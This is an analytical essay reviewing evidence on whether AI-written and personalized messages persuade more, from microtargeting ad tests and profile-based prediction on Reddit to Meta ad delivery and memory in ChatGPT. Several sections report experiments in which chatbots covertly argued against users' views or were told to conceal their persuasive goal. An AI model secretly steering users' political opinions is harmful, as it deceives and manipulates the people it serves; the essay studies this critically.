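Some of the strongest evidence that people differ in what persuades them comes from tests of ready-made video ads. In 2023, Ben Tappin, who later worked on the large conversation experiments, published *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* with Chloe Wittenberg and others. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first tested ads on two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) and universal basic income, with more than 23,000 participants. Each person watched one randomly chosen ad or, in the control group, received only basic information about the policy.

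The researchers used these results to identify the ad that worked best overall and to train a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best on a person with particular traits. More than 5,000 people then took part in a second phase, which had a control group and three groups that saw either the best ad from the first phase, a random ad, or the ad the model had picked for them. The model used one to four traits, such as party, age, ideology and moral values.

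Ads matched on just one trait were about 70% more persuasive than the single best ad. This is a demanding comparison because that ad had outperformed the others in a large test. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that targeted ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, which implies that the advantage on basic income was well below 70%.

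A 70% gain is much larger in relative terms than the gain in the conversation experiments, where personalization accounted for about a twentieth of the total effect. Part of the difference is that the videos had a smaller effect to begin with. If the best single video moved opinion by 3 points, a 70% gain would add 2.1 points, whereas the conversations moved opinion by more than 9 points in total. But 2.1 points would still be almost five times the gain from personalization in the conversations, and it would come from personalizing on a single trait. So on at least one issue, different kinds of people probably did respond best to different ads.

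Adding a second, third or fourth trait brought no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they hadn't found much evidence that "microtargeting works", referring to fine-grained targeting. This suggests that party or another single trait captures most of the predictable differences in what persuades people. If so, richer profiles would add little.

But the model could have lacked the data to learn from more traits. Suppose 500 people watch each ad and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the researchers divide the viewers into two equal groups, each group's average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If they divide them by four yes-or-no traits into 16 groups of about 31 people, the standard error rises to 4.5 points, which is larger than most ads' effects. Machine-learning models reduce this problem by sharing information between groups,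 but they can't remove it. An operator with millions of users would face it much less, at least if it could observe whether they had changed their minds.

In a second study by the same team, the model chose which of three issues to talk to each person about, instead of which argument to use on one issue. According to Gilbert + Tobin, targeting did slightly worse than showing everyone one well-tested ad, but clearly better than running ads with no testing or targeting. This would make sense if opinion on one of the issues was easier to shift for nearly everyone, because targeting would then add little.

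*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) describes a similar experiment during the 2020 presidential election, in which the choice of baseline also matters. A model was trained on data from people randomly shown one of five anti-Biden ads, then used to choose ads for later participants. Targeting had no significant average effect on partisans, but dislike of Biden rose by 8.7 points among people without a party who hadn't yet voted. The comparison was with a random ad rather than the best one, so part of that increase could come from dropping the weaker ads, which requires no information about the viewer. A large effect in one subgroup is also more likely to be due to chance than an effect across all participants.

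### Do groups rank messages differently?

Personalization helps only if different messages work best on different groups. It isn't enough for messages to move one group more than another. Suppose one message moves Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 2, and every other message moves each group less. The first message is then the best one to send to everybody, and targeting by party doesn't help.

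Many reported differences between groups may be of this less useful kind. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found a significant difference between partisans in only 12 of 90 tests, and chance alone would produce four or five at the usual 5% threshold. Prior concern about climate change made a significant difference in 26 of the 90, with larger effects on people who were already concerned. But if every message had larger effects on them, knowing how concerned people are would help a campaign decide whom to contact but not what to say. The study also found that messages with larger effects on attitudes didn't have larger effects on donations, so a persuader might need to rank messages separately for each outcome.

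In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford compares the sources of variation in how persuasive people found the personality-matched ads that Simchon and colleagues tested. People differed enormously in how persuasive they found the ads in general. Differences between the ads were smaller, and the effect of personalization was much smaller still. Stafford concludes that campaigns should worry far more about persuading everyone than about fine-tuning messages for particular groups.

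That is sensible advice for a campaign with a personality score, but it doesn't show that $s$ is small. The smallest of the three differences reflects only the part of the fit between person and ad that one trait, openness, could predict. The rest of that fit is included in the unexplained variation. The large differences between people may also partly reflect how they use a rating scale, since some people give almost everything a four.

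To predict those hidden differences from a profile, a persuader needs to know how people react as well as have the data. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, used large randomized experiments to test techniques such as moral reframing, which are supposed to suit particular subgroups. The subgroup differences that theory predicts were "at best unreliable", with mixed results across issues. For ads in general, Hewitt and colleagues found that features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. Stafford, citing research by David Broockman, adds that political practitioners are no better than the public at guessing which ads will persuade.

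A year of conversations with an assistant could reveal that a user values loyalty without showing whether an appeal to loyalty would change her mind about college tuition. In the formula, $R$ is lower when information is missing about either the person or what persuades people like her. Tappin and his colleagues got the second kind of information by first testing every ad on thousands of people.

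### Messages written for one person

Their model could choose only among existing ads. A language model can write a new message for each person, so a limit estimated from a fixed set of ads may not apply to it.

Having more messages to choose from alone increases the gain only slowly. $E(k)$ rises from 1.16 for five messages to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so 200 times as many messages would less than triple the gain.

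More importantly, new messages may have a larger $s$. Campaigns pay for ads with broad appeal and leave out arguments that would interest only a few people. No campaign would film an ad about the pension age for a 58-year-old roofer with a bad knee and a brother who retired early. Such an ad might move him by 10 points and have little effect on almost everyone else. Because collections of campaign ads contain nothing like it, they probably understate how much people's responses could differ across all the messages a language model could write. The model can also tailor a message to a particular person from the start, whereas the formula describes picking the best of several messages written without that person in mind.

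The drawback of a new message is that no one has tested it. The model has to predict what would persuade the roofer, and if the prediction is wrong, he may get a worse message than the generic one. The formula never gives a negative gain because it assumes that the persuader gives the profile exactly as much weight as it warrants.

Experiments have so far given little sign that being able to write new messages makes tailoring more effective. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's tailored messages were more persuasive than its generic ones. Choosing among tested videos about immigration based on a single trait worked better than giving GPT-4 a longer profile and complete freedom over the text. The experiments covered different issues, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but it suggests that knowing how people responded to earlier messages may be more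 useful than being able to write new ones.

The large conversation experiments partly combined the two by having a reward model choose among newly written replies, and the participant's profile still added less than a point. However, the same language model wrote all the candidates for the same point in the conversation, so they were probably quite similar. If so, even an excellent profile could have added little.

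## Whether rich behavioral profiles improve tailoring

A detailed record of someone's behavior helps a persuader only if the system can infer something about the person from the record and then predict which message will move that person. There is good evidence that systems can make the inference, but much less that they can predict which message will work.

### Inferring what a person is like

The early work used Facebook likes. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm with 300 of someone's likes could judge their personality more accurately than their spouse could. Matz and Kosinski (2019) describe similar inferences from tweets and transaction records, including inferences about political ideology and sexual orientation.

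"More accurately" here means closer to the person's own answers on a personality questionnaire. Such an algorithm lets a persuader skip the questionnaire, but it only estimates traits that the advertising experiments had already measured directly. If tailoring to openness adds little with questionnaire scores, estimating those scores from likes won't make it more effective.

Language models can go beyond fixed traits and describe a person in words. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to write profiles of Reddit users from their old posts and comments. One profile describes someone who cares more about enjoying an experience than about its cost, and who doubts the idea of getting one's money's worth. This is much closer to what a persuader would want to know than a high score for openness.

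However, the researchers didn't check the descriptions against the people themselves. The model also read the post the user was defending, so part of a profile may paraphrase it.

A separate test on survey data checked whether a model could infer a person's answer to one question from their answers to others. It predicted correctly 43.5% of the time without those other answers and 53.1% of the time with a profile based on them. So a history can help a model work out what someone thinks, but, as with party and the flat tax, knowing someone's opinion is different from knowing what would change it.

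### Predicting which argument will change a mind

Park and colleagues' main experiment tests this second ability. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The data cover 1,676 posts by 1,326 users who had each written at least 15 earlier posts or comments. A model had to predict which comments earned a delta.

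Their system works in four steps:

1. A model reads the post and writes a query about something the post leaves open. For a post on healthcare, it might ask whether the author puts individual autonomy above collective benefit.
2. A search program finds the author's old posts and comments that best fit the query.
3. A second model, the profiler, summarizes them in a short list of points about the author.
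4. A third model, the predictor, reads the post, a comment and the profile, and answers yes or no to whether the comment would change the author's mind.

The researchers had the profiler write many profiles for each post, then trained it to prefer those that led to correct predictions, so they didn't have to decide in advance what a good profile contains.

They scored the predictions mainly with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted deltas that were real) and recall $R$ (the share of real deltas that the model found):

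$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They also report the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | F1 without history | F1 with profile | AUC without history | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
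| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.38 | Not reported | Not reported |

The headline improvement in F1, from 0.33 to 0.47, makes profiles look more useful than they were. F1 depends on how readily a model answers yes, and a profile can change that without helping the model tell good arguments from bad ones. AUC avoids this problem by measuring only how well the model ranks comments. The larger Llama model ranked about 68 of every 100 pairs correctly with a profile, compared with 65 without one. GPT-4o mini ranked comments slightly less accurately with a profile, even though its F1 rose.

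The strongest predictor, GPT-5, hardly benefited. The researchers regard its result as a lower bound because they trained the other parts of the system for GPT-4o mini and didn't retrain them for GPT-5. This is reasonable, but a stronger model might already infer most of what it needs from the post. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Even a real improvement in prediction may not help much with tailoring, because it could come from recognizing authors who change their minds easily. The researchers also didn't test profiles based on someone else's history, the equivalent of Hackenburg and Margetts's wrongly tailored messages, so the benefit may not depend on whether the history is the person's own.

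With the smaller Llama model, training the profiler improved predictions for moral and everyday questions but not for political posts, which made up about a quarter of the data. Park and colleagues suggest that group identity dominates political persuasion. If so, the individual details in a long history matter least for politics, the subject of most of the persuasion experiments. The evidence for this is weak, though, because training did improve predictions for political posts with the other models.

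Demographic profiles generally did worse than the trained ones, which supports Teeny and Matz's complaint that demographics are a poor basis for personalization. But the experiment used the profiles only to predict responses to comments that strangers had already written, not to write or choose messages. The comments came from a forum where other researchers did send people tailored messages, in a disputed covert persuasion experiment.

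### Whether more history helps

The same project includes a direct test of how much data is useful. The researchers skipped the profiler and gave each predictor the user's most recent posts and comments in full. These are the F1 scores:

| Predictor | No history | 10 records | 50 records | 100 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
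| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Ten records of history helped one of the three models, and 500 made all three perform worse than they did with no history. The extra records may still have contained useful information. An ideal predictor could ignore whatever didn't help, so the decline shows that these models couldn't pick out the relevant parts. Newer models may be better at this.

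Selecting and summarizing the records worked better than supplying them all, but random selection worked nearly as well as careful selection. With the larger Llama model and the trained profiler, F1 was 0.43 for randomly chosen records, 0.44 for the most recent ones, and 0.47 for those found by the trained query. The model scored 0.33 with no history, so random records gave about three quarters of the improvement achieved with the trained query.

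The researchers also scored each record by how well profiles based on it predicted deltas, and the rankings from the three predictors were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.08). They conclude that each model needs profiles made for it. A less favorable reading is that the scores mostly reflect noise or the quirks of each model. If an old comment really revealed what would persuade its author, the models' rankings should be more similar.

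One result counts against the argument that conversation makes profiles redundant. For comments made mid-exchange, the larger Llama model predicted better from the profile (0.38) than from the preceding turns (0.27). However, giving it both lowered the score slightly, to 0.36. The model evidently wasn't making full use of its information, so the difference between profile and conversation may reflect the model's limitations as much as the value of a profile.

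The formula for the gain predicts diminishing returns to better profiles, but there is little evidence for this. In the tests of ready-made political videos, using more than one trait added nothing. Neither those tests nor the Reddit results show how much a system would gain from years of data if it handled them well.

### One trait and an invented phone

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people in the United States a one-line ad for an invented phone, Xphone. A human or GPT-3.5 had written the line to appeal to people high in either openness or neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions). Participants rated the ad on five-point scales and then took a personality test.

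People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's ad for open-minded people higher than other viewers did (4.14 against 3.71) and said they were more likely to buy the phone (4.14 against 3.69). The ad for anxious people did no better with its intended audience than with other viewers. The intended audience's stated intention to buy was lower (3.77 against 4.15), but the difference was not significant.

These comparisons show the same ad to different people. Someone high in openness may be more interested in a new phone whatever the ad says, which would produce the same result. Measuring the gain from tailoring would have required showing similar people a generic ad as well.

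Participants then saw all four lines together and chose one. The two written for open-minded people received 58% of the choices, although the audience was mixed. That looks more like a difference in general appeal than a reason to give each person a different ad.

In a second study, 800 people chose between a complete ad made by humans and one made with AI. Neither ad used information about the viewer. People preferred the AI ad 59.1% of the time. The share ranged only from 56.6% to 63.2% across six age groups and didn't differ significantly between men and women. So the AI ads had broad appeal, at least across the age and gender groups that demographic targeting would use. One researcher picked the best AI versions for the test, which gave those ads some advantage.

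Neither study compared a tailored message with a generic one, so together they don't show that generic AI ads beat tailored ones. The second study compared AI with humans, and it differed from the first in using newer models, adding AI-generated pictures and measuring choices instead of ratings. Both studies also relied on what people said, since the Xphone wasn't for sale.

### Heart rate and pupil size

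A system could also respond to signals a person doesn't put into words. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that recorded heart rate and pupil diameter. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received a summary of how much the signals had varied during the person's latest turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

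For the first two conversations, participants didn't know the chatbot could receive the signals. They rated it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it received them and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole study, sensing (giving the chatbot the signals) was associated with an extra 0.57 points of movement towards the chatbot's position. People moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

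An effect of 0.57 points out of a possible six is about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, roughly 22 times the personalization gain in the large conversation experiments. The interval is very wide, from about 1 to 18 points. Small studies that reach statistical significance also tend to overstate effects, because only a large estimate can pass the threshold.

A bigger problem is that the researchers switched the signals and the instruction to adapt on and off together. They had tried them separately in a small preliminary test, in which judges looked for emotional adaptation in the model's replies. The judges found it in 99.6% of judgments when the model had both, but in only 15.1% when it had the instruction alone. The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that the model read anyone's feelings correctly or that doing so made it persuasive.

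With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. A simpler explanation may be that people found direct statements more persuasive than questions, in which case a chatbot could get the same benefit without a sensor. Giving the model someone else's signals, with the same instruction, would have tested this.

The study still identifies a kind of data that a typed conversation can't replace, since people may not mention that an argument has made them tense. It is unknown whether a model can make good use of this data, and most people don't talk to chatbots through a headset.

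### Who sees the ad

The experiments described so far used paid participants or old discussions. The best-known field evidence comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). In three Facebook experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people, the researchers matched ads to users' extraversion or openness. Matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

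These are relative increases in rare actions. If 10 of every 100,000 people who see an ad buy something, a 50% increase means five more buyers. That could easily be worth the effort for an advertiser, but it is little evidence of how much the ad influenced a typical viewer.

The profiles also contained very little information. According to Stillwell (2017), one of the researchers, a company needs only a single Facebook like to target potential customers effectively. If the effects are real, they show that a weak signal can be useful in advertising, but not that a rich profile would work better.

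Critics questioned whether the match caused the effects. Facebook's algorithm learns who is likely to respond to an ad and shows it to more people like them, rather than to a random selection of the chosen audience. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. *The A-B Test Deception* distinguishes random assignment of an ad from actual exposure to it, which the platform controls.

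Suppose two ads are equally good, and an audience contains some people who click on 30% of ads and others who click on 10%. If the algorithm shows the first ad to a group that is 60% frequent clickers, its click rate will be 22%. If it shows the second ad to a group that is 40% frequent clickers, its click rate will be 18%. The first ad's click rate is 22% higher, even though each person would have been just as likely to click on the other ad.

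The 95% intervals for the increase in purchases and other conversions in the three experiments were 25% to 90%, 9% to 58% and 5% to 27%. A bias of 9% in the second experiment or 5% in the third would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to zero, and biases of that size seem quite plausible in this setting. The first experiment's interval would reach zero only with a much larger bias of 25%.

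In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) accept that ad-delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general but consider them highly unlikely to explain these results. One reason they give is that which ad did better depended on the audience's personality. An algorithm that found more frequent clickers for one ad would make that ad look better with every audience. To imitate the effect of matching, it would have to favor different ads with different audiences, and do so in more than one study.

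This makes the simplest version of the criticism less convincing, but it doesn't restore random assignment. An ad's content affects who the algorithm shows it to, so the distortion could depend on the match between ad and audience. Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018), in *Psychological targeting*, go further and argue that the 2017 findings count against the claim that such targeting is powerful enough to need regulation.

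### A live test with language models

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written ads through Meta, Facebook's parent company. Three models, including GPT-4o, wrote ads for articles in *The Guardian*, and the researchers picked the best ones for a single travel article. Each ad targeted women, men, people aged 18–24 or people aged 55 and over in the United Kingdom. The ads used only one fact about their audience, so they were even less personal than most laboratory profiles.

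The models personalized in three ways. They changed the tone, introduced a theme that wasn't in the article (such as nostalgia for older readers), or emphasized details already in the article that might suit the group. Each campaign compared these versions with a generic ad and with an image that had no ad text. The table gives the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented or otherwise engaged:

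| Audience | Image only | Generic | Adapted tone | Added theme | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Ages 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Ages 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three strategies had a significant overall effect. Adapting the tone reduced engagement among older adults, which was the only significant result for a particular audience.

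Across all four audiences combined, the engagement rate was about 22.0% for personalized ads and 20.6% for generic ones. This 1.4-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 1.9 points either way, which does not account for Meta's choice of viewers. The data are therefore compatible with personalization having slightly reduced engagement or having raised it by about three points, a relative increase of about a sixth.

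The image without text also had a pooled rate of 20.6%, so adding generic text made no difference on average. This made the setting a poor one for detecting the effect of better text. Liking a travel ad is also very different from changing one's mind about a policy.

El Fraihi and colleagues then asked 800 people from the same four groups which ad they found most appealing. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic version (37% to 42% of each group). Yet on Meta, the generic ad had the lowest engagement rate of the five among women and young adults. Older adults most often chose the ad with an added theme as the most appealing to them personally, but thought people like them would prefer the one with the adapted tone, which was the version that reduced engagement.

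Surveys can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of tailoring. In the experiments by Matz and colleagues (2024), people often rated tailored ads higher, whereas here people said they preferred the generic ones, and their behavior did not clearly support that preference.

Meta's own estimates of cost-effectiveness generally favored personalized ads. In each of the four audiences, the ad that Meta rated most likely to win also had the highest engagement rate. The researchers see a gap between what the platform rewards and what users respond to, but it may just reflect differences too small for the statistical test to confirm.

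### How text changes the audience

Personalization most clearly affected who saw the ads. In another experiment, the researchers set no limits on age or gender and let Meta choose the viewers. They ran each version in 30 identical ad sets to average out chance variation in delivery.

With only an image, about 62.7% of the people reached were men. When the text used a tone meant for women, the share of men fell to 54.4%. A version that emphasized details for young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. But Meta apparently didn't expect the article to interest older adults, and two of the three versions written for them lowered their share from 14.1% to about 8%.

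The baseline had no text, so some of each shift could come from adding any text, personalized or not. Comparing the versions for men and women avoids this problem. The audience was 64.2% male for the tone meant for men, almost ten percentage points more than for the tone meant for women, so the wording did affect delivery.

This is direct evidence of the mechanism behind the dispute over the 2017 experiments. It also allows a rough estimate of how much difference gender alone could make. For the image-only ad, 26% of women and 21% of men engaged. An eight-point shift towards women would raise the overall rate by

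$$0.083 \times (26 - 21) \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

or less than 2% of its level. That is too little to explain even the smallest of the 2017 effects. But Meta can select people by much more than gender, including their past behavior with ads, and those differences could produce a larger bias.

The comparison of engagement rates in the live test has the same weakness. Meta's testing tool assigned people to a separate group for each ad, then selected who in each group would see it. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the results as a description of how the ads perform in practice, where the platform always selects the viewers.

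A platform can use years of behavioral data to show an ad to people who were already interested, and so get better results without making the ad more persuasive. Better results from a tailored ad therefore don't by themselves show that rich profiles make messages more persuasive, though the distinction may not matter to an advertiser.

### When people notice the tailoring

A message that draws on a detailed profile can reveal how much the sender knows about the recipient, who may dislike that. The available evidence is mostly about how people react when told they are being targeted. Meguellati and colleagues cite research in which people often failed to notice personalized ads in a chatbot's replies. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, people trusted it less and found the ads more intrusive.

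In the headset study, persuasiveness ratings dropped after participants learned about the sensing, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Participants' movement towards the chatbot's position showed no such drop. Since everyone learned about the sensing halfway through, the lower ratings could also come from the order of the conversations. One participant said that even after the disclosure, they couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

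In their studies, Carrella and colleagues tested warnings that appeared when a language model judged the match between a person's personality and a political ad to be "too good to be true". The warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted ads. But an ad that suits an open-minded reader doesn't show that the sender knows anything private. People might react quite differently to an argument that uses private information, such as one for a higher pension age that mentions their bad knee.

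Neither the headset study nor the warning studies varied how much personal information the messages revealed. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the profile, and an assistant could follow the same rule. It might emphasize retraining for less physical jobs when talking to the roofer, without mentioning his knee. That would probably seem less intrusive, but it would also rule out some of the most specific messages, where a long history should have the greatest advantage over a few demographic facts.

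## Whether memory and repeated conversations add persuasive power

An assistant that someone uses for months can return to an issue many times and remember how each attempt went. Repetition would help a persuader just as much if it knew nothing about the user, so it can raise the persuasive effect without raising the personalization gain. Memory could raise both if what the assistant learned in earlier conversations helps it argue better. The best evidence from long-term use comes from eight weeks of covert persuasion, which had very little effect.

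### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
- the same kind of chatbot without this modification;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade the person.

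Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations.

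The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.09 SD, or ±0.05 SD if people's earlier and later opinions correlated at 0.8. Even at the top of the wider range, the effect would be about 0.12 SD, a third of the overt conversation's effect.

What this implies for a deployed assistant depends on how often the policy came up. Most people don't ask a chatbot about economic policy very often, and a chatbot that waits for its topic may wait for weeks. Suppose that some users had the equivalent of one overt conversation and the rest never raised the subject. Ignoring any fading, the share who had such a conversation would be

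$$\frac{0.034}{0.36} \approx 0.09$$

or about one user in eleven. The covert arguments would then have been as persuasive as the overt ones, and nearly all of the shortfall would come from a lack of opportunities.

At the other extreme, suppose everyone discussed the policy with the chatbot once a week. Each discussion would then have moved people by only about 0.004 SD, again ignoring fading, so the covert arguments themselves would have been extremely weak. The average effect fits both cases equally well. An assistant that brought up the topic itself might persuade far more people in the first case, but would have little effect in the second.

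The experiment is therefore good evidence that laboratory studies overstate persuasion of every kind, because the effect almost disappeared when people were in a realistic situation. It is much weaker evidence about personalization. None of the three conditions separates the effect of remembering a user from the effect of arguing with one, so memory could have a large benefit that the experiment missed because the AI had too few chances to use it.

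### Whether secrecy weakens an argument

The covert and overt conditions differed in more than how often people heard the arguments. Other experiments give little reason to think that people respond better to an AI that is open about trying to persuade them, though it remains possible.

*Just the Facts* (2026) examined how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Some participants learned in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimated difference from the standard version was −1.79 points, with a 95% interval from −6.11 to +2.48, so the warning did not detectably change the effect.

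*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure made a chatbot less persuasive. In the experiment, 1,500 people in Britain talked for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Some saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would take, the method it would use and an order to conceal its goal. The chatbot's server received no information about who had seen the card, so the chatbot couldn't change its behavior in response.

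The cards may explain why the two studies differ, because hearing that an AI will argue with you is different from reading that someone has told it to hide that it is doing so. Either way, secrecy should have helped Kalla's covert chatbot or made no difference, so the amount and quality of its arguments are the more likely reasons for its weak effect.

A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't argue as freely. Someone who asks for help with a household budget may tolerate one remark about tax policy, but ten statistics in a row would reveal the chatbot's purpose. *Just the Facts* suggests that this constraint would make the chatbot less persuasive. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, only 5.7% of the people who had leaned towards believing the conspiracy theory came to lean against it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

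Brevity alone was less of a handicap. Telling the AI to be as short as possible while staying persuasive cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of claims fell by about a third, to 17.7. Its effect on belief was not credibly different from the standard version's. But almost 18 claims is still far more than a covert persuader could slip into an answer about something else. In the experiment with champion debaters, the AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to about 12 claims and slowed its replies.

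### Familiarity with the chatbot

Kalla's overt condition is also relevant to whether people are easier to persuade once they know a system. Participants in that condition had already been using the unmodified chatbot, and Chen and colleagues had expected trust built through such use to make chatbots more persuasive.

There is no obvious sign that a history with the chatbot adds persuasive power. In the large British conversation experiments, where participants had no history with the system, the average effect was 9.4 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, this is about 0.38 SD, almost the same as the 0.36 in Kalla's experiment. The comparison is rough because the issues and models differed, and some people may have used the chatbot too little to form any opinion of it. Using an experimental chatbot for a few weeks is also very different from spending a year with an assistant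 that has helped with a divorce or a tax audit.

Conversations with AI may change feelings more readily than policy views. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that such conversations can make partisans less hostile to the other side. But people can come to like their opponents more without accepting any of their arguments, so this is not evidence that a familiar chatbot would be better at changing someone's mind about a policy such as a tax.

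### How long the effects last

The effects of repeated conversations can add up only if the effect of one lasts until the next. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first of their large experiments again after a month and found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment on college tuition, about 5 points of the original 13-point effect, or 38%, remained after five weeks.

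David Rand, a senior author of two papers on AI persuasion, told AFP that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The British figure in the research itself is lower, at 36–42%, and is the better one to use. Rand also said that effects lasting a month are comparatively rare in social science.

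Fading can explain part of the gap between the overt and covert effects in Kalla's experiment, but not most of it. If participants answered the final questions straight after the overt conversation, the 0.36 SD would be an immediate effect. With 36–42% of it remaining after a month, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15 SD, which is still about four times the covert effect.

### What repetition could add up to

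A simple model shows how effects might accumulate. Suppose that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, that each adds 10 points, and that 40% of whatever effect has built up survives to the next month. If $T_n$ is the total effect just after conversation $n$, then

$$T_n = 10 + 0.4 \times T_{n-1}$$

The first conversation takes the total to 10 points, the second to 14, the third to 15.6 and the fourth to about 16.2. The total approaches

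$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16.7 \text{ points}$$

and then stops growing, because each month's fading cancels out the new conversation. Just before each conversation the total would be down to about 6.7 points. On these assumptions, years of monthly persuasion would be only two thirds more effective than a single conversation, and most of the extra would arrive by the third month.

The result depends heavily on how effects fade. The follow-ups measured what was left after about a month, but not whether the remainder keeps fading at the same rate. If it lasted for good, each conversation would leave 4 permanent points, and the total just after the twelfth would be

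$$10 + 11 \times 4 = 54 \text{ points}$$

It is hard to believe that anyone could move a typical person this far on a 100-point scale. Some of the model's other assumptions would fail first, most likely the assumption that every conversation shifts opinion by the same amount. An AI that makes 37 claims in the first conversation has probably used its best arguments, and people who have already moved 20 points have less room to move further. The model also assumes that nobody argues the other side in the meantime.

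Its most important assumption is that the conversations happen at all. Applied to overt conversations like those in Kalla's experiment, the model predicts that two of them a month apart would produce an effect of

$$0.36 + 0.4 \times 0.36 \approx 0.50 \text{ SD}$$

The covert chatbot achieved 0.034 SD in about two months, roughly a fifteenth of this. It seems not to have delivered anything like a full persuasive conversation each month, either because the topic rarely came up or because the arguments were too weak when it did. The result doesn't suggest that the model is wrong about fading.

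### Repetition and the gain from tailoring

The same model can be applied to tailored and generic persuasion side by side. If tailoring adds 0.43 points to each conversation, as in the large experiments, and both kinds of effect fade at the same rate, the gain approaches

$$\frac{0.43}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.72 \text{ points}$$

So the gain from tailoring grows, but the generic effect grows by the same proportion, and tailoring's share of the total stays the same. Running the existing experiments for longer would probably not make personalization look important.

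Tailoring would add more if its effects lasted longer. Suppose that 50% of the tailored effect survived each month, compared with 40% of the generic effect. The tailored total would approach 10.43 / 0.5, or about 20.9 points, against 16.7 for the generic one. The gain would then be 4.2 points, almost ten times the gain from a single conversation. An experiment that measured opinions immediately after a conversation would miss nearly all of this gain.

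Tailored effects may plausibly last. While working, a roofer may think of an argument about his own job more often than one about the national budget. An assistant with memory could also notice that an earlier doubt had returned and address it before it reversed the previous month's persuasion. These possibilities are only reasons to measure persistence separately for tailored and generic messages. The 36–42% figure measures how much of GPT-4o's effect remained, not whether personalization helped it last.

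### What memory does to ChatGPT's answers

Memory in a commercial product could change what people read about politics, even though it isn't designed to persuade. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The test ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, at the end of the midterm campaign.

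The participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Some asked where candidates stood or how tariffs had affected the country, and others asked for voting advice or news of a local rally. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Participants also described their politics to the researchers, who didn't share this with ChatGPT.

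Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer on a scale from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). Neither model had information about which answers had used memory.

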